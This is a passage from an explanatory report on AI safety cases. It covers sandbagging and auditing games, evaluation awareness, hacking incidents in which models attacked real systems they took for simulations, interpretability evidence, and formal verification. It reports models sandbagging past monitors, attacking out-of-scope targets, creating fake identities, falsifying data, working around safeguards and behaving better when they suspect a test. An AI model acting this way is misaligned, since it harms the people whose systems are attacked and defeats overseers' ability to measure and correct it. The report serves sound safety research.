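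Test results depend heavily on how many attempts the model gets. A model that succeeds 3 per cent of the time looks harmless if it gets one attempt at each task. But with 100 independent attempts, it has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and an attacker may need only one success.

Tests can also overstate a model's ability, because the model may have seen the answers to an old benchmark during training. When OpenAI tested the hacking skills of GPT-6 Astra, it therefore added a test built from software vulnerabilities at most three months old.

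### Sandbagging

Elicitation relies on the agent trying to do well. An agent that sandbags deliberately underperforms on a capability test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. A model might sandbag to protect its own aims. Flawed training could also accidentally cause sandbagging, for instance if developers tried to remove a dangerous skill but only taught the model not to display it.

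*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that AISI and its partners staged to find out whether testers could catch models that deliberately underperform. A red team trained five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the question contained a secret password, which let the organisers confirm that they still had the ability. The other three were honest, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

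A blue team then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, compared with an average of two and a half from random guessing.

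One technique did work well. When the blue team trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a question from the test, the model's full performance returned in every case. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. But a developer who wants to know what a model can do does not need to know whether it was holding back, and Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a routine precaution.

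The precaution has limits. Training on examples from other tasks did not restore performance, so testers need at least one correct demonstration of the task they care about. A demonstration is easy to produce for a quiz but much harder for an attack that no human expert knows how to carry out. Models trained to respond to a password may also be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for its own reasons. Probes were more informative than reading transcripts, but the double negatives caused false alarms. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites later evidence that probes work differently from model to model and generalise poorly from one type of deception to another.

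Reading a model's written reasoning has also become a less reliable way to catch sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when told to, could strategically underperform without alerting monitors designed to catch this. The AI news site Transformer quotes the company's conclusion that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". It also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as very worried that Astra is already sabotaging safety-related tasks it dislikes. OpenAI's tests had Astra underperform on request, so they leave open whether it does so unprompted, as Williams fears.

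### Which inability arguments have expired

Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4 relied on the model being bad at long, complex tasks and at hiding its reasoning during them.

Developers of the leading models can no longer argue that a harmful plan would fail merely because it is long. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. In the hacking incidents discussed below, Claude models worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

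The second inability has weakened. OpenAI found Astra better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and less likely to put incriminating information there. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task depends on inside innocent-looking text. That still supports the narrower argument that if a harmful task requires a lot of written reasoning, a monitor can read it. But the range of tasks Astra can do without writing out its reasoning has grown considerably. AISI's tests suggest that the length of tasks a model can do this way may have risen about tenfold.

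OpenAI has also stopped arguing that its best model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. Under its rules, OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as Critical if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and execute new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached this level. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks.

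Some inability arguments were still in use in September 2026. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as able to help people make known chemical and biological weapons but not new ones, because several weaknesses limited its ability to replace scarce human experts. The company also saw no sign that the model could develop novel offensive hacking capabilities. In AI research, Anthropic considered the model far from able to replace its scientists and engineers. It found no sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI, and outside testing supported these conclusions.

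These arguments are much narrower than those of 2025. Testers find it hard to judge whether a model can do what only a few experts can, or what nobody has done before. METR has already questioned the research argument, as the previous section described. The arguments also have to be renewed often, because new models follow quickly. Anthropic published its findings on Opus 5.5 on 22 September and released Mythos 5.2 seven weeks later.

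For the pathways in which an agent goes rogue, then, developers increasingly need evidence about what it tends to do.

### Scenario tests and automated audits

The usual propensity test is a honeypot, a staged situation in which the agent could gain something by misbehaving. OpenAI built one for Astra from very difficult hacking exercises, in which an agent scores by retrieving a secret text, called a flag, from an assigned target. OpenAI hid a second flag in the surrounding test infrastructure, which the agent was not supposed to attack. In the hardest cases, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure 55.4 per cent of the time and Astra never did. Astra solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3 per cent of runs.

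A result like this applies to the scenario tested and perhaps to similar ones. A developer who had seen only the honeypot result would have had no warning of how Astra behaved in another simulated hacking exercise run by AISI, in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs. Its actions included creating fake identities to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 2 of 500 runs.

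Since nobody can write every scenario by hand, developers also use automated audits, in which one AI system invents situations for another and looks for bad behaviour. Anthropic's public tool for this, Petri, turns a short instruction into a long simulated conversation with fake tool results. The auditor can try thousands of situations, but it still depends on somebody's idea of what to look for.

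Auditing games measure how well such searches work. Organisers plant a flaw in a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers. Three of four teams found the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only converse with it. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model, and the teams knew that something was wrong with it.

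In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea with 56 models. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or excessive deference to users, and planted each one in four models using different combinations of training methods. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

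The auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary conversation alone. Its best tool, which used another model to generate many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. That tool found the flaw more than 80 per cent of the time when the target had learned it from documents describing the behaviour. It helped much less with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing.

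These rates probably make auditing look more reliable than it is, because every model had a planted flaw and the auditor never had to decide that a model was sound, a task AISI's blue team did badly. However, Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest auditor available now, and a stronger one may catch more flaws. The main lesson for a safety case is that an audit that finds nothing is modest evidence. If an audit catches 58 per cent of flawed models and never accuses a sound one, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from, say, 10 per cent to only about 4.5 per cent.

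### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

Another weakness of every propensity test is that the model may know it is being tested. To measure this evaluation awareness, researchers show a model transcripts of tests and of real use, and ask it which are which. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

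*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested this on nine leading models, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) used newer tests and models and found scores from 0.76 to 0.89. Each commercial developer's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

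Scores for test awareness are hard to compare across studies because they depend on which model wrote the transcripts and how the question is worded. Li and colleagues found that every model they used as a judge rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, whatever the task. They also found that wording chosen for one model could understate another's awareness by up to 0.08. Asking a model directly should show the most it can recognise, but only if it answers honestly, and a model that was sandbagging could pretend not to know.

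A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted, so testers also search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Apollo Research found such remarks in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. GPT-5.5 had made them in 27.7 per cent at the lower of those settings. These figures are minimums for how often the models recognised a test, because a model may do so without writing it down.

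Anthropic tries to address this with interpretability tools, which read a network's internal activity. For Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator used these tools to examine each audit transcript, and a judge then decided whether an internal sense of being tested had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found this influence in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema objects that the figure gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. This is a serious omission because readers need both to decide how far to discount the test results.

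Developers can measure the effect, at least roughly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed models in a honeypot where they tended to cheat, then added a line to the instructions saying the environment was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with extra safeguards, cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but a developer could easily run the same comparison across its whole set of tests.

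### Fewer failures and more awareness

A model's rate of bad behaviour in tests can fall because the model behaves better or because it has become better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 30 per cent of tests, testers will see it misbehave in 14 per cent of them. If a later version recognises 90 per cent, they will see it misbehave in only 2 per cent, even though it behaves no better in real use.

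The anti-scheming study from the previous section ran into this problem. Schoen and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how often models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or concealing relevant information, before and after deliberative alignment training. Across a wide range of new scenarios, the rate fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But the models' reasoning often mentioned being tested. By altering that reasoning, the team showed that models acted covertly less often when they thought they were being tested than when they did not. Some of the improvement was therefore probably specific to tests, though nobody could say how much.

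The figures for Astra and Sol follow the same pattern. All come from the Astra system card, including Apollo's result on falsified data.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automatic safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the forbidden location in the hacking honeypot | 55.4% | 0% |
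| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Received a serious misalignment flag in simulated staff use | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Mentioned being tested in simulated staff use | 2.8% | 9.6% |

The two rows on simulated staff use come from OpenAI's most realistic test. The company had each model continue 54,218 real coding tasks set by its employees, starting from the same point, while another model simulated the software's responses. When a judge compared Astra's simulated work with the original, it identified the simulation as real 42.6 per cent of the time. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would do so 50 per cent of the time.

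OpenAI also compared the two models on only the tasks where neither had mentioned a test. Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol, which counts against the idea that awareness of being tested explains the whole improvement. But Astra may have recognised some tests without saying so in its written reasoning, and it leaves more out of that reasoning than Sol did. Apollo had three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

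Anthropic has met the same difficulty. It reported that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on most measures of alignment, but also that the model's stated awareness of tests rose significantly. In October 2025 the company declined to publish full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognised them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). Withholding misleadingly good results was honest, but it left readers without a measurement of the model's behaviour in those scenarios.

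A well-behaved model would also recognise tests, and more capable models recognise more things generally, so high test awareness does not mean that a model is faking good behaviour. *Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) found no model, among the 13 open-weight reasoning models it examined, that reliably behaved well only because it suspected oversight. The models mostly either declined to misbehave or misbehaved while acknowledging the test.

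### When models took the real world for a test

Testers usually worry that an agent will behave better in a test than in real use. In 2026, Anthropic's models caused harm in the real world while describing it as a simulation.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three of the four hacking incidents mentioned in the previous section. All four happened during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. At first Anthropic treated the incidents mostly as operational failures, because the models' reasoning kept referring to a simulation. By September, in its alignment assessment, Anthropic regretted inferring what the models believed from what they wrote, and attributed the behaviour to two kinds of misalignment: recklessness, and reasoning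 biased towards whatever let the model continue.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious code in the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the code, and the model used a password leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Investigators later showed fresh copies of the model each result it had received, one at a time and without the context. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly labelled only 1 per cent as real during the incident.

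Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to write that it might be real, but did not significantly change its actions. The model abandoned its original route for uploading the code only when a line of text stated explicitly that the machine was live and on the public internet. Reminding the model which systems were in scope stopped it 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it read, and 40 per cent of the time if it had taken three steps since.

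The other models went wrong in different ways. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped after recognising a real company's name, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, it backed off in only 5.5 per cent of runs. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company and assumed it had permission to attack. An early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to give up, but the quit command was broken. The broken command matters to anyone designing tests, because when Anthropic replayed the research model's incident with a working way to quit, the model quit every time within four steps of losing its target.

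Pre-release testing had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had judged Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, though it noted that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. After the incidents, the company built a simulated hacking exercise that could not be solved by permitted means. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, and Opus 4.8 did so in 39 per cent. The earlier tests had missed this large difference because none of them combined an impossible task with mixed evidence about whether the environment was real.

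Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic chose between two versions. One was trained on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. The other was not, and it did slightly worse on the alignment tests, though the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it more usable, a decision the company now considers a mistake.

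These incidents show that a propensity test measures how a model behaves given what it believes about its situation. To predict how the model will behave in real use, a developer also has to know what it will believe about real situations. Suppose an agent never misbehaves when it believes a task is real, misbehaves 30 per cent of the time when it believes a task is simulated, and mistakes one real task in 1,000 for a simulation. If it handled 10 million real tasks a day, it would misbehave on 3,000 of them.

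A developer therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model knew it was a test. In the simulated hacking exercise, two newer models took severely harmful actions, Opus 5 in 31 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent, always after stating that the environment was fake. They were right, so Anthropic is unsure how far the result applies to the real world. AISI has the same doubt about Astra's attacks in its simulation. The safest aim is a model that behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested, because its test results would then apply to real use even if it recognised every test.

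### What a thousand clean tests can show

The effect of awareness on a safety case can be worked out with Bayes' rule, which says how much to change one's mind after seeing evidence. Suppose that before testing, a developer thinks there are three possibilities:

- There is a 90 per cent chance that the agent is sound and never fails.
- There is a 5 per cent chance that it is openly faulty and fails 1 per cent of tests.
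- There is a 5 per cent chance that it is sound only when tested. It recognises every test and passes, but would misbehave in real use.

The agent now passes 1,000 independent tests. A sound agent would do this for certain. An openly faulty one would do it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. An agent that is sound only when tested would also do it for certain. To update the probabilities, multiply each starting figure by the chance of a clean run and divide by the total:

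Total = 0.90 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.00004 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.95

P(sound) ≈ 0.90 / 0.95 ≈ 94.7 per cent

P(openly faulty) ≈ 0.000002 / 0.95 ≈ 0.0002 per cent

P(sound only when tested) ≈ 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 5.3 per cent

The tests have almost ruled out an openly faulty agent. The chance that the agent behaves safely only when tested has risen from 5 per cent to 5.3 per cent, because making an open fault less likely makes the other possibilities more likely. Another million clean tests would leave it at 5.3 per cent. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from this possibility, which these tests cannot detect. The 3/*n* bound from the section on risk levels applies only to behaviour in tests.

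The example assumes that the agent recognises every test, which no model measured so far can do. Suppose instead that it recognises 90 per cent of them and fails 1 per cent of the rest. It then fails 0.1 per cent of tests overall and has about a 37 per cent chance of passing all 1,000. If it does pass them all, the probability that it behaves well only when it knows it is being tested falls to about 2 per cent. That fall comes entirely from the 100 or so tests that the agent mistook for real use, so a developer would gain more from making tests realistic than from running more of them.

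Haroen and colleagues take a different approach, which works even if the model knows it is in a test. They train a copy of the model on invented documents that make a claim believable, for instance that monitoring has broken down whenever a certain notice appears. Then they compare its behaviour with and without the notice. They checked the method on models they had instructed to pursue a hidden goal only when nobody was watching. In one scenario, a sales assistant could hide a company's bad practices from a customer. Before the extra training, the model hid them in 11 per cent of runs when a notice said monitoring was off, and it often held back because it suspected a trap. After the training, it hid them in 90 per cent of runs with the notice.

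The method has side effects. The training often damaged the models' reasoning, which the researchers had to repair. In one set of coding tasks, it also raised the rate of cheating from 3 to 32 per cent when the model had been told that monitoring was on. A change in behaviour is good evidence of a hidden propensity if it appears only with the notice. If nothing changes, the model may have no such propensity, or it may not have believed the documents.

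### Evidence from inside the model

If behaviour can't distinguish a sound agent from one that is sound only when tested, their internal activity might. Suppose an interpretability tool flags 60 per cent of agents that are sound only when tested and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound ones. Starting from the 5.3 per cent above, a flag would raise the probability that the agent is sound only when tested to 40 per cent, which ought to stop a release. A single check that raised no flag would lower the probability to about 2.3 per cent, whereas a million more behavioural tests would leave it at 5.3 per cent.

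Anthropic tried such tools on the 2026 incidents. One, the natural language autoencoder, translates a model's internal activity into a paragraph of ordinary text. Investigators applied it to the 234 steps where Mythos 5 had called its environment simulated. At 44 of these, the translation indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text did not. A second tool measures how closely the model's internal activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a given word. It found slightly raised signs of uncertainty where the model had written confidently. Together, these results suggest that Mythos 5 may have had doubts it did not write down.

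Anthropic rightly called this evidence weak. The translations can include plausible details with no basis in the model's activity. They can also have innocent explanations. In 4 per cent of Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions, the translations described the model as rationalising, or building a justification for continuing. But the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, so the translations may only have been describing that text.

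Other experiments give mixed results. In *AuditBench*, tools that looked inside the model did worse than the best tools that only conversed with it. One of these internal tools, which pushed the model's activity towards honesty, reduced the auditor's success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good clues that the auditing agent failed to use. Haroen and colleagues cite work in which models learned to control their internal activity well enough to avoid some probes, so a deceptive model may eventually be able to manipulate this evidence too.

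In its investigation of the incidents, Anthropic treated agreement between its two tools as meaningful evidence that a concept was present in the model's activity. But it relied most on the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting those. An agent that hides its thinking could mislead investigators through both, so tools that examine the model's internals are still useful. However, these tools can produce false information and miss planted flaws, so for now they are better used as an extra check than as the main safeguard.

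To give interpretability a larger part in a safety case, a developer would need real values for the invented 60 and 5 per cent above. Researchers can measure these rates on models with planted flaws, as they do in auditing games. But nobody has a collection of models that became deceptive on their own, so nobody knows whether the same rates would apply to such models.

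## What mathematical proof can and cannot establish

An agent that passes every test may still fail on an input nobody tried. A proof can cover all possible inputs. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise specification, with a machine checking each step of the proof.

Suppose a company lets an agent buy supplies and puts a small program between the agent and the bank. The program keeps a running total and approves a payment only if the new total stays within a limit. The specification is that if the total is within the limit before a request, it is still within the limit afterwards. In Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs, all of this takes a few lines:

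```
def step (limit spent amount : Int) : Int :=
  if 0 ≤ amount ∧ spent + amount ≤ limit then spent + amount else spent

theorem step_safe (limit spent amount : Int) (h : spent ≤ limit) :
    step limit spent amount ≤ limit := by
  unfold step
  split <;> omega
```

The first two lines are the program, the theorem is the specification, and the last two lines are the proof. The command `split` divides the problem into two cases, and `omega` settles inequalities between whole numbers. If the program approves the payment, the new total is the sum it has just compared with the limit. If it refuses, the total does not change. These two cases cover every request, which testing could not do. Three 64-bit numbers have about 6 × 10⁵⁷ combinations, and checking them all at a billion tests a second would take about 2 × 10⁴¹ years.

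It doesn't matter who wrote a proof, as long as a proof checker verifies it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a language model can produce nonsense without doing any damage, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program, so people can examine it thoroughly.

But the theorem is about whole numbers with no size limit. If a computer stores the total in 64 bits and lets it wrap round, a large enough payment would make the total negative, and the program would approve it. If two copies of the agent sent requests at the same moment, the program might check both against the old total. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that payments go through the program. In each case the proof would still be correct, but it would describe a different system from the one the company was running.

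### From 20 person-years to a few weeks

The best-known verified program is seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls what other programs can access. Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by red teams on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

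Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned the expectation behind each test into a theorem that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the length of the proofs as about 180 million lines. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that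 fuzzing had missed.

The weeks and the 20 person-years are not directly comparable, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification describes, whereas a library that never crashes could still return a wrong answer every time. Claude did prove some stronger properties, for example that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matched a formal description of Python. The researchers had to rely on testing to check whether that description was right. They ran more than 1.7 million random programs, and the results agreed with the standard version of Python 99.95 per cent of the time, with known edge cases accounting for the rest.

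The library proofs assume a single-threaded program running on a modelled RISC-V processor and a modelled version of Linux. They don't cover faulty hardware or programs that do several things at once. Most servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model, but *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering an x86 Linux program from start to finish. Both projects verify the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

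A proof that a program is correct always relies on something beneath the program that the proof does not cover. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes fuzzed a verified version of zlib and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software the verified program ran on.

### Securing the software around an agent

These methods suit the conventional software that surrounds an agent: the isolated environment it works in, the program that checks its permissions, the log of its actions and the mechanism that halts it. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £22 million on eight projects to see whether AI can help prove such software secure. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists the containment of AI agents among the projects' targets. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an early result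 from Anthropic, in which Claude Opus 5.5 formalised the company's toolkit for building agents after a couple of short prompts. The work led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, add that finding bugs this way doesn't establish that the remaining code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions.

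The configuration error behind Anthropic's hacking incidents shows how much it matters what a proof assumes. A proof about the isolation software would not have helped if it assumed the configuration was correct. If the theorem had also covered the configuration, the attempt to prove it would have failed, and somebody might have found the error before the exercises began.

In the hypothetical safety case for the coding agent, 60 blocked attempts supported an upper limit of 1 in 20 on the chance that the agent could obtain its weights. A proof about the access controls could rule out software bugs as a way to reach the weights. The developer would still need evidence about the risk from stolen passwords and from administrators granting the wrong permissions.

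None of this covers the agent's choices. The payment program keeps the purchasing agent within its spending limit, but the agent can still spend the whole amount on the wrong supplies or send it to a fraudster. When Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public repository, a permission checker could have stopped it by forbidding all uploads. To block that upload while allowing harmless ones, the checker would have needed a formal definition of malicious code.

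### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio, Russell and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proof to the effects of an agent's choices. It defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification, given the world model, and supplies a certificate that others can check.

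The proposal compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering brought the rate below 0.4 per cent. The comparison supports having a theory, but engineers could measure loads and materials, and the proposal has to supply measurable equivalents for an agent.

Suppose the purchasing agent now orders medicines for a hospital. Its safety specification might have three requirements: spending stays within the monthly budget, no order for a controlled drug goes out without a pharmacist's approval, and the chance that any of 50 essential medicines runs out during the month is below 1 in 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should set limits like the last one, ideally by collective deliberation.

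The budget and the approval rule need almost no world model, because they concern the hospital's own software. The rule about shortages needs a model of stock levels, daily use and delivery times. The model also has to include how these change together, since an epidemic can raise demand and delay deliveries in the same week. To model people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the actions a person might take instead of predicting which one they will choose. The model might allow a pharmacist to approve an order at any time within two days, and the verifier would have to show that the specification holds no matter when in that period the approval comes.

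The verifier receives the agent's proposed orders before anyone sends them. It calculates an upper limit on the chance of a shortage, then either issues a certificate or rejects the plan. If it rejects the plan, the hospital uses its standing order. Nobody has to understand the network that proposed the orders. Where an exact proof is not feasible, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker guarantees, such as an estimate that becomes more accurate with more computing power.

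Such a guarantee is only as good as the world model, and they give a simple formula for the loss. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps will meet its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a month of 720 hourly steps and an ε of 1 in 10,000,

(1 − 0.0001)⁷²⁰ ≈ 0.93

Errors in the model could cause a failure rate of 7 per cent, far above the 1 in 1,000 in the specification. Keeping the failure rate from these errors to 1 in 1,000 would require an ε of about 1.4 in a million. By the 3/*n* rule from the section on risk levels, confirming such a small ε by observation would take about 2.2 million hours without an error, or some 250 years at one hospital. Observing 250 similar hospitals for a year might be enough. This is feasible for medicine deliveries because they happen every day, but not for a catastrophe that has never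 happened.

### A stronger proposal and a programme that changed course

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that building AI to provably satisfy human requirements is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. They write that even an inscrutable system could be required to prove that each action it recommends is safe. This takes advantage of the fact that a proof can be easy to check even when it is very hard to find. But they also hold that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough for such proofs, and most of the disagreement is over whether this is true of physical and social systems.

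ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out in 2024 to show that leading AI systems could do useful work under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a verifier much like the one in the hospital example. ARIA later stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part because many of the abilities that team was to develop now seemed likely to arrive anyway (ARIA, 2025). It moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, who has since become the programme's director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme had turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

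The change is sensible for a programme with limited time and should produce useful tools. Nobody has tried the gatekeeper idea on a powerful general agent, so the change doesn't refute it. But the best-known public effort to develop the idea now has a different main goal.

### Models, harm and the size of networks

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that the function of about 40 per cent of human RNA is unknown. A proof that a new molecule can't harm anyone would need that knowledge and much more. Proofs about institutions would be harder still, because people change their behaviour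 in response to the system.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount, and that the model needs only enough detail for the specification in question. They add that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, so writing them down is better than leaving them implicit. These are good replies, but they don't show that the guarantee will be strong enough to use. If the hospital's model allows for a pharmacist who never approves anything, no ordering plan can prevent shortages of controlled drugs, so the verifier will reject every plan.

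They also argue that an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably only if somebody can model its world accurately. That doesn't follow as directly as they suggest, because a verifier has to rule out every escape route, while an agent needs only one that works and might find it by stealing a single password.

The two sides are closer on harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague in borderline cases and that whether advice is harmful can depend on many different facts. They rank specifications from none to a complete account of everything people might want, and think substitutes for the full idea will often be enough. A good substitute avoids judging intent. For instance, a rule against the agent copying its weights is hard to formalise, because the agent could encrypt them or send them in pieces. It is easier to formalise a rule that no more than a gigabyte of data may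 leave the building each day. If the weights fill a terabyte, sending them out over the network would take 1,000 days however the agent disguised them, though compression could shorten that. The rule would also be a nuisance for a company that needs to send a lot of data.

Proving something about the network itself is harder than the proof about payments, which needed only two cases. A trained network contains billions of numbers and can't be reduced to a short list of cases. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Researchers have had more success with small networks that control machines. Ammann's programme is pursuing neural certificates, which are compact mathematical objects that imply the desired property and are much easier to check than to find. One kind uses a quantity that, like the height of a ball in a bowl, falls at every step until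 the system reaches a safe state. If such a quantity exists, the system must reach that state, however complicated its controller. A power grid has measurable quantities from which to build such a certificate. Nobody has found a certificate for "this agent is not going rogue", so the more plausible proposals check the agent's proposed actions instead of the network.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

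Some writers think proof is impossible in principle. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that even if someone built a safe system, no one could prove it safe. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* argues that complete control is unattainable, partly because of incomputability, the existence of problems that no program can solve.

Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioral property that some programs have and others lack. A behavioral property concerns what a program does rather than how its code is written.

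No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever send a forbidden message. For any program *P*, a second program can be written that runs *P* in a sealed simulation and then sends the message. The second program sends the message exactly when *P* finishes, so a perfect checker could be used to tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

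The theorem still allows proofs about individual programs. The payment program has the kind of property Rice described, and a few lines were enough to prove it. The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". A developer can refuse to run anything the checker can't verify, though this means rejecting some safe programs, and can write software in a style that is easy to verify. Haider's conclusion is about control defined as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. The claim in a safety case is much narrower, so Haider's conclusion doesn't rule it out. For a trained agent, the practical obstacles are its size and the lack of a specification.

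### Backdoors that no inspection can find

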